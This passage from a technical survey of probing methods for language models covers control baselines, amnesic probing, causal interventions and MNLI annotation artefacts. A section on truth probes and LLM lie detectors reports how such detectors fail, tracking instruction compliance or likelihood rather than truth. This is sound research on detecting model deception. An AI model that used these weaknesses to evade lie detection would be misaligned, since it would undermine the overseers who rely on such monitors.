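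They then resampled the data to make both answers equally common. The linear probe scored 70.53% on BERT and 60.41% on its random copy, and the probe with a hidden layer scored 85.91% and 73.09%. The random copy still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so its score doesn't come from the label imbalance alone.

### Knowledge of context or of word classes?

The large gap on parts of speech shows that pretraining taught BERT something a random network lacks, but it does not show that BERT encodes context. By definition, the exact rule leaves in the filtered data only words that never occur in training and words that occur there with several labels. If the rule covers 98% of the OntoNotes test words, only about 4,100 remain, and most of those probably never occur in training.

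Random encoders are at a particular disadvantage on words missing from the probe's training data. Suppose "guitar" occurs in that data and "ukulele" does not. The two words appear in similar sentences in the pretraining text, so a pretrained encoder gives them similar starting vectors. A probe that has learned to label "guitar" a noun will then probably do the same for "ukulele", whatever the rest of the sentence contains. In a random encoder, the two starting vectors are no more alike than those of "ukulele" and "although". BERT's lead could therefore come from the grammatical information in these similarities between words, rather than from the use of context that "The Met is closing soon" illustrates.

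A lexical baseline, which Ray Choudhury and Kalra do not include, would help to decide between the two explanations. This would mean running the same probe on BERT's own pretrained starting vectors and scoring unseen and ambiguous words separately. If the probe scored close to 81.62% on unseen words, word classes would explain most of the gap. On ambiguous words, any gain over the starting vectors would have to come from context. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing would serve the same purpose.

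Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, come closest to the missing test. For every layer of BERT-base, including the starting vectors, they trained probes on 1,000 EWT sentences, using only words that carried their most frequent tag, and tested them on words that did not. Accuracy was very low in the first layers and much higher in the later ones. The test's design makes accuracy low at the start, because a word's starting vector is the same in every sentence and the probe predicts the tag it learned for that word. The rise is good evidence that BERT's upper layers carry context about part of speech, since the word alone would lead the probe to the wrong tag. Even so, accuracy stayed 23 to 42 points below that on the ordinary test, so the probes still relied heavily on the word.

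### The objection to codelength

If filtering is enough to separate trained from random encoders, codelength may be superfluous. Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that it is, at least for simple probes on large datasets. They start from a standard approximation for the number of bits needed to describe a dataset D with a given kind of model:

L(D) ≈ −log₂ P(D | θ̂) + (p/2) log₂ n.

Here θ̂ stands for the best-fitting weights, p for the number of weights and n for the number of examples. The first term is the code length of the labels given the fitted probe, and the second is the code length of the probe itself. The second term depends only on p and n, which are the same for BERT and its random copy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra infer that codelengths should not depend on which encoder produced the vectors, and therefore question whether codelength is a better way to compare encoders.

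That inference leaves out the first term. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 with one encoder and 0.5 with another, each label takes 0.15 bits with the first and 1 bit with the second. Over the two million training words in OntoNotes, the difference is about 1.7 million bits. Their own formula therefore gives a shorter code for the encoder whose vectors fit the labels better.

A weaker version of the argument does follow from the formula. If encoding the probe always took the same number of bits, codelength would rank encoders in the same order as the probe's total training loss, and researchers could report the loss instead. But the formula is a poor approximation for probes of this size. For a linear probe with 30,760 weights and 2.07 million examples, its second term, the bits needed to encode the probe, is about 323 kilobits. Voita and Titov measured only 192 kilobits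 for the labels and the probe together on the OntoNotes part-of-speech data, even with ELMo's longer vectors. Their variational code also kept far fewer hidden units for real tags than for random ones, so the number of bits needed to encode a probe varies with the data.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not compute codelengths, and they say that their argument is not a general criticism of the method. Filtering deals with memorisation by testing the probe on items it could not have memorised, while codelength keeps the repeated items and includes the effort of learning them in the measurement.

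### Word distance in syntax probes

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovers parse trees from distances between word vectors. Most grammatical links join words that are close together, an artefact that means the probe can find many of these links by favouring neighbouring words.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes, and a variant that also predicts the direction and type of each link, on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences, some of which separate subject and verb with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single prepositional phrase also misled the probes. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", they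 tended to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The predictability of the words made little difference.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data are partly responsible, because most of the links in them join adjacent words. An experiment by Kunz and Kuhlmann supports this. They trained a probe to predict the type of link between two words from BERT's vectors for those words. When they trained it only on adjacent words and tested it on words more than four positions apart, its score was no higher than 46% at any layer. Training on links of all lengths raised the best score on the same test items to 85%. So the vectors contained enough information to identify most long links, but the probe trained on short ones had not learned to extract it.

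The structural probes did far better than a baseline that uses only word distance, so distance does not explain all of their results. They also generally did better than the encoder's raw vectors without a trained map. They lost this advantage over the raw vectors on links about ten levels down in the tree and on nested clauses such as "The cat that the fox chases moves", where the inner subject and verb are adjacent.

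In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion weights. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. When they scored each grammatical relation separately, distance predicted accuracy almost perfectly for some, such as negation, and poorly for others, such as the link between a word and the conjunction "and".

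The probe also recovers a relation less often when the words that govern it are more varied, even after allowing for distance. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries are among the easiest relations to recover, and links between a main clause and a "because" clause are among the hardest, although passive auxiliaries and these clause links are about equally common. The average share of recovered links thus combines relations that a probe can find from a few familiar words with relations that require a more abstract representation of the sentence. Word co-occurrence alone does not explain the pattern, since none of the results held when Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences.

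### Comparing the probe with the text alone

Researchers now probe for many properties besides grammar, and surface cues in the text can predict those too. One safeguard is to train a second classifier on the text instead of the model's vectors. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict what kinds of capability a user's request calls for. On the ordinary test data, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all parts of the label right for 94.02% of requests, compared with 83.26% for a classifier given only which words occurred. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's score fell to 60.45% and the word-based classifier's to 38.64%. The probe's score on the ordinary data therefore depended partly on surface cues, but its lead over the word-based classifier roughly doubled when those cues were misleading.

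Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such comparisons into a scale:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach, and the ceiling is the score that the whole input allows. In one experiment, small Transformers learned to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the type of data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the property, not because the representation had got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

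Garg also reexamined four well-known claims: that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements and the demographics of their users. Some claims hold up against a baseline computed from the text, but the text largely explains the results behind others.

Subtracting what the text predicts adds uncertainty, because that amount is itself an estimate. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had trained on a benchmark, by separating suspect items from items the model could not have seen. Such a probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and date. After Braun corrected for these differences, one result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the correction varied so much between random splits that allowing for its uncertainty raised p to 0.0745.

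### Truth probes that track likelihood and compliance

A truth probe is a classifier that predicts from a model's vectors whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own reply is a lie. One source of confounds is that developers train chat models to be honest and to follow instructions, so a true reply is usually also likely and compliant. A probe trained on ordinary examples can learn any of these three properties. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that early layers seem to capture surface features of statements, and that truth probes trained on those layers generalise poorly.

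von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built test sets that pull these properties apart. In the compliance test, the model has to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", obeys it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false reply more likely than a true one. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a true reply above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal.

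On the compliance test with Llama 3.3 70B, all the earlier probes but one scored between 0.03 and 0.39. Scores that far below 0.5 show a consistent error rather than a random one: the probes ranked false statements that followed instructions above true statements that didn't. The exception scored 0.956, but it got the order completely wrong on a third test, of the private beliefs of a character the model plays. Fewer probes ranked statements wrongly on the likelihood test, and several scored close to 1.

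Another experiment shows how a dataset can hide such failures. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther, producing 8,916 replies. Most earlier probes separated true from false replies well, with scores of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false reply followed an instruction to play a character and no true reply did, so a probe could separate them using the instruction alone. When both replies followed the same instruction, the score of a probe that reads the model's vectors after the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of a probe trained on pairs of true and false replies to identical prompts barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data removed only that cue, leaving the others, and it scored 0.032 on compliance.

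von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts together with questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that truth no longer went with compliance or likelihood. It scored 1.000 on all three tests. They expected this, since they had designed the training data to break the same correlations. The 0.976 it scored on the role-play replies with identical instructions is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.171 on those role-play replies, and none of the three confounds explains why.

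## Whether a model uses the information a probe finds

Clean test data and good baselines can show that a property is decodable from a representation, but not that the model does anything with it. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative, and its last hidden layer has two components. The first, h₁, is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism. The second, h₂, is 1 if the review is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The network's output is

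y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂.

A probe can predict tense from h₂ with 100% accuracy, but changing h₂ from 1 to −1 has no effect on y, so the network does not use the information about tense. If the weight on h₂ were 5 instead of 0, tense would strongly affect the output, but the probe's accuracy would be the same. Codelength and V-information would not change either, because they too depend only on the vectors and the labels. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher has to change h₂ and observe the output.

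### Properties that cannot help with the task

Trained networks also keep information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained two versions of each sentence encoder on premise-hypothesis pairs from MNLI. One version learned from about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the labels. The other learned from the same number of ordinary pairs, where tense could help. They did the same for subject number and object number (singular or plural), then probed the frozen encoders for each property.

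The two versions gave nearly the same results. In a recurrent network that averages its word vectors, the probe for tense scored 82.9% when tense had varied in training and 82.8% when it had not, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four encoders and three properties, the largest difference was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, the averaging network's score for tense fell to about 61%, still above chance.

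These results have a weakness. Nobody knows how much tense matters in ordinary MNLI, and if it hardly matters, the two versions should score alike anyway. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task in which they controlled this. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into some strings, always after the first position, and later probed for its presence. There were four versions of the data:

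- Noise: c appears in a random half of the strings.
- Uncorrelated: c appears in premises that begin with a.
- Partial: c appears in premises and hypotheses that begin with a, so it gives some help with the task.
- Full: c appears in both strings whenever the premise entails the hypothesis, so it gives the answer away.

The probe detected c well above chance in all four versions, including the one where c was pure noise. When the researchers shrank the encoder, its accuracy on the task stayed about the same but the probe's accuracy fell. An encoder with spare capacity apparently retains parts of its input that its task doesn't require. The encoders in both experiments were small and did not include Transformers, but the results refute the general rule that a network encodes a property because its task requires it.

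### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT-base uses a property, by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring how well the model still predicted words. Their method has five steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Each row w of its weights is a direction in the space of vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that lies along w: h̃ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w. If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2 and h̃ = (1, −1). Now w·h̃ = 0, and the same holds for every other vector, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
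3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Stop when the classifier does at most one point better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and count how often it predicts the correct word.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions. Removing anything can do damage, so only a larger drop than this one is evidence that the property matters.

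The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The table shows the results for the last layer, with the words visible to BERT. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
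| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the closest match to the unused tense information in the toy network. A probe predicts them far better than chance, but removing them from the last layer did not make word prediction worse. When the target word was hidden from BERT, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers lowered its accuracy slightly, so BERT may use the information before the last layer.

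Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property (p = 0.87). In their table, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the size of the drop in performance is −0.09. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties only a very strong correlation could have been significant. Properties with more directions removed also always had larger drops. Counting only the drop beyond the random control raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still not significant. Belinkov also cites a study in which properties that were easier to extract did tend to guide a model's predictions. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the lack of correlation that decodable information can go unused.

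Besides the overall drop in accuracy, the pattern of BERT's errors suggests that it uses part of speech. With the target word hidden, removing information about the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Removing random directions did not reduce accuracy on determiners. After the tag information was removed, BERT more often predicted nouns and verbs where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and", as one would expect from a model that had lost information about word classes. It did so for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal.

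The layers where removing information hurts a model are not always the layers where probes do well. With the words visible, removing the coarse part-of-speech tags did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although a probe could read them from every layer with over 80% accuracy. Tenney and colleagues place part of speech in the early layers, but they measured where a probe gains access to it rather than where BERT depends on it.

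### Collateral damage and leftovers

BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removing random directions hurt performance more than INLP did for two of the three properties, so by the method's own rule those two results were no longer evidence that the model uses the information.

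They then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE removes everything about the property that a linear classifier could use, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Each cell gives word prediction after removing the property and after the matching random removal.

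| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With these methods, the random control does almost no harm, and removing the property has a clear effect in all three cases. But the effects are much smaller than the original ones. BERT loses 23 to 29 points when the 45 fine tags are removed, compared with 82 originally. Most of the loss in the original experiment on dependencies and fine tags seems to have come from general damage to the vectors.

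Even a more precise method can't separate properties that share a direction. Subjects tend to come early in English sentences, so removing "subject" may also remove some information about word position. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 coarse tags but reached only 74% for dependency labels, so INLP had also removed other useful information in that case. Full recovery doesn't prove that INLP removed only the target property, because the labels may help the retrained layer make up for other losses.

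Linear removal can also remove too little. Suppose that, on one component, nouns have values near 0, while half the verbs have values near 5 and half near −5. The two averages are the same and no single threshold separates the classes, so a linear method has nothing to remove, but the next layer can still easily separate them. Something like this seems to happen in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered most of the information, presumably from traces that a linear classifier could not use.

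### Switching a property instead of removing it

BERT never processes a vector without any part of speech in normal operation. A less drastic change switches the property to another value, such as from singular to plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches on sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", where BERT fills in the verb. They targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and used the number of "keys", which should not affect the verb, to detect side effects.

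They scored each intervention with separate probes, trained on other sentences. Completeness measures how close the probe for the target property comes to the intended answer. Selectivity measures how little the probe for the other property changes, and differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares real with random labels. For example, if the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a switch to plural, completeness is 0.9. If the second probe's probability that "keys" is plural drops from 0.95 to 0.65, it has changed by 0.30 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.95 = 0.68. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which they call reliability, is 0.78.

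No method was reliable in every layer, but all the methods that switched the value were more reliable than those that removed it. More reliable interventions changed BERT's choice of verb more, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number. This counts against the idea that the changes are mostly side effects. Belinkov describes an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for number to correct the internal vectors of a recurrent language model, which then did better on sentences that test agreement, while its general word prediction hardly changed.

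### Swapping parts of representations

An interchange intervention replaces a vector inside the network with one from a run on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to construct the new value. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. The researcher then runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the vector at that location, and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the location does not supply x + y to the output, even if a probe can read the sum there. This test is much stricter than checking whether performance drops, because the hypothesis predicts an exact output for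 every pair of inputs.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used such swaps to test the directions that probes find. They gave Llama 2 7B the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, each followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. A probe trained on the vector of the name's last token predicts the birth year, and its weights define a direction v. To test v, they took a base person and a source person and replaced the base's component along v with the source's:

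new vector = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v.

If the model uses v, its output should now place the birth of a person born in the 1920s closer to the source's decade.

An ordinary least-squares probe failed this test completely, and the reason lies in how it sets its weights. Along each principal component of the vectors (a set of uncorrelated directions), the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

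where cov is the component's covariance with birth year, σ² its variance, n the number of people, and λ a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. Take one component with a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0001, about what chance produces with 8,000 names. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 1, so the meaningless component gets four times the weight of the real one. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best, they are 0.19 and 0.00008. A probe with such a penalty is a ridge probe.

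| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error in decade after the swap | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicts birth year best on its own data, but swapping along its direction leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The ridge probe predicts less accurately, but a swap along its direction halves that error. This direction is close to one that Emneby and colleagues trained directly on the outcomes of swaps.

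Held-out accuracy is not a safe substitute for an intervention. Testing on new names would have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe here, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small Transformer trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe predicted even new data about ten times better than the ridge probe did, and steering along it still had virtually no effect.

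The theory covers regression on continuous quantities, whereas most linguistic probes are classifiers, and the experiments include only one large model. Even so, the result shows that a failed intervention can mislead. Llama 2 uses a direction for birth year, but a researcher who had tested only the least-squares probe would have concluded that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a probe for true and false statements. It splits the model's vectors into many features. Disabling features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as disabling the features that best matched the probe's weights.

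### Reconstructing vectors from linguistic features

A probe's accuracy also gives no indication of how large a part of the representation a property makes up. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, which runs in the opposite direction. It predicts the model's vectors from linguistic features by ridge regression. The score is the share of variance that the prediction misses:

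unexplained variance = Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)².

They then leave out one group of features and refit the probe. If all the features together leave 60% unexplained, and leaving out syntax raises that to 63%, syntax explains three percentage points that the other features can't.

Leaving out either word meaning (represented by fixed word vectors) or syntax raised the unexplained variance in BERT-base, and leaving out word meaning had the larger effect. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT's syntactic information is not just a by-product of word identity, which agrees with conditional probing results for RoBERTa. But their syntactic features include the word's position and sentence length. BERT's input vectors include a component for position, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may be unrelated to grammar.

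The two kinds of probe differed most clearly on a speech model that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from the model's top layers with fair accuracy, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance there. Even so, a model can use information that explains little variance. In Llama 2, the ridge direction for birth year had little weight on the component with the greatest variance, which varied about 6,700 times as much as the ridge direction. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding probe describes only the vectors and can't show what the model does with them.

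### Probed and prompted answers

A researcher can also ask a generative model for the property and compare its answer with a probe's. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two kinds of analogy. The rhetorical task is to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that parallel a given phrase, and the narrative task is to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct candidates rank above the incorrect ones.

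On the rhetorical task, a probe on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights scored 0.93, but the model itself scored only 0.18 when prompted. On stories, the probe and the prompted model both scored about 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.90 and 0.91 on the rhetorical task when prompted. McGovern and colleagues infer that the small model encodes rhetorical structure but can't use it when prompted.

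The paper's baseline undermines this interpretation. Ranking candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, better than any probe on the vectors, because parallel phrases usually stand close together. The vectors came from whole sermons, so they could carry information about position, while the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that cue. The probe had also learned from labelled examples. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore reflect differences in the information available to each method more than knowledge that the model fails to express.

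*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using questions about which of two events causes the other. It takes the probe's reading and the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run on each question, and pairs each question with a twin that reverses cause and effect. It also intervenes on the direction the probe reads, to test what that direction does inside the model.

### What an intervention adds

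Suppose a probe reads the subject's grammatical number from a layer of BERT. This result alone supports only the claim that number is decodable from that layer. Suppose researchers then edit the layer's representation along the directions the probe uses, switching the number from singular to plural, and the verb changes from "locks" to "lock". If the neighbouring noun's number stays decodable and a random edit of the same size has no effect, the experiment supports the stronger claim that information along those directions helps determine the verb in sentences of this kind. This claim is limited to the layer, the kind of output and the sentences tested. The directions may also encode a property that merely correlates with number, so researchers need to test sentences in which number and that property do not coincide.

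Barez and colleagues point out that removal tests what happens when the information is missing, while swapping tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. If a model has two copies of the information, swapping one could change the behaviour even though removing one would not. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because the model may have another copy, or because the probe may have found the wrong direction, as it did for birth year.

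By this standard, there is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict words. The effect of removing part-of-speech information survives gentler removal, exceeds the random control and falls mainly on function words. Elazar and colleagues did not test semantic roles or coreference, so their experiments do not support treating the edge probing scores for those two tasks as evidence that a model uses that information.

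## MNLI and the cues that give away its labels

On MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, a cue as slight as the word "never" in one of two sentences can help a model do better than guessing. This is because of how people wrote the sentences.

### Sentences written to fit a label

In natural language inference (NLI), a model labels a pair of sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MNLI as a more varied successor to SNLI, a Stanford corpus of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are all image captions. MNLI's premises come from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one hypothesis that is definitely correct, one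 that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |

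MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, of which 393,000 are for training. Four more workers labelled each pair in the development and test sets, and the majority of the five labels became the official one. In 1.8% of these pairs no label got three votes, and standard evaluations leave them out. The training data cover only five of the ten genres. The "matched" test set uses the same five, and the "mismatched" set uses the other five to test whether a model can handle genres it was not trained on.

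To fine-tune BERT on MNLI, researchers feed it the premise and hypothesis as one text with a separator between them. If the output layer gives scores of 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so the model predicts entailment. Training raises the probability of the correct label in any way that works, including ways that don't use the premise.

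Early results suggested that even a simple model might score well on MNLI. Williams and colleagues tested a model that represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors and so ignores word order. It scored 64.8% on the matched set, compared with 36.5% for always choosing the most common label and 72.3% for one of the best systems of the time.

### How the cues arise

Workers who have to write three sentences for every premise soon find shortcuts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates three of them with one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

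| Label | Hypothesis | Quick method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Replace details with something more general |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose that the premise does not mention |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

All three labels are correct, but "at least", "to help" and "not" predict them even without the premise. The instructions for SNLI may have made this worse. Their example pairs a description of two dogs running through a field with "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in the finished corpus.

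Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that 79% of MNLI training hypotheses with the word "never" are contradictions. If each label makes up a third of the data, contradictions are 0.79/0.33 = 2.4 times as common among these hypotheses as in the whole set, a log ratio of 1.2 bits. Phrases can be stronger cues than single words. Hypotheses with "there are no" are contradictions 92% of the time, and those with "because he was" are neutral 78% of the time, while the best phrase for entailment predicts that label only 72% of the time.

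A classifier needs many cues to do well, because no single cue covers much of the data. Of the five top contradiction words in MNLI, the most frequent occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. In SNLI, a classifier can also use hypothesis length, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

### Classifying without the premise

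A hypothesis-only classifier, trained and tested without the premises, measures how well these cues together predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues used one whose only features were single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, while always guessing the most common label would get about 35% on either.

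In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a recurrent network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. The MNLI figures are for the matched development set, and the others are for test sets.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
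| MNLI | People wrote hypotheses for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Converted from another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
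| FN+ | Converted from another dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Converted from another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier does better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten corpora. The two largest relative gains are on the corpora whose writers worked to a given label, which supports Gururangan and colleagues' explanation. But gains can have other causes. The pairs in SPR come from proto-role labels, and a typical hypothesis states that a participant was sentient. A reader can accept this of "experts" and reject it of "the campaign" without seeing the premise. A classifier that does the same is using word meaning, which is hardly an artefact, although it is not inference from a premise either. In FN+, the cue is bad grammar. Its makers produced hypotheses by replacing single words, and the wrong replacements often left sentences like "That is the way the system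 creations". In samples that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

### Do models with both sentences use the cues?

A hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut can solve part of a test, but not whether a model that receives both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of such use by splitting the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three systems trained on full MNLI pairs scored 87.6% on the easy matched pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

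Pretraining narrows the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues made a stricter split, in which the cue phrases in easy pairs all point to the correct label and those in hard pairs all point to a wrong one. InferSent, an older recurrent network, scored 92.7% on easy MNLI pairs and 54.4% on hard ones. BERT-base scored 95.2% and 75.0%, and RoBERTa-base 96.5% and 81.4%. Some of RoBERTa-base's remaining 15-point gap may come from labelling errors rather than shortcuts. If a pair has the wrong official label, a cue in it is more likely to point to a different label, so these errors would tend to collect among the hard pairs.

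A better test changes the premise and leaves the cue in place. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took items that a classifier could label from part of the input, then edited the rest so that a different label became correct. RoBERTa-base models trained on the full input could adjust their predictions to the edits despite the strong cue. Srikanth and Rudinger argue that a hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on artefacts because it is given nothing else, so its success does not prove that other models do the same. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that some models trained on full inputs still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

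### Word overlap and HANS

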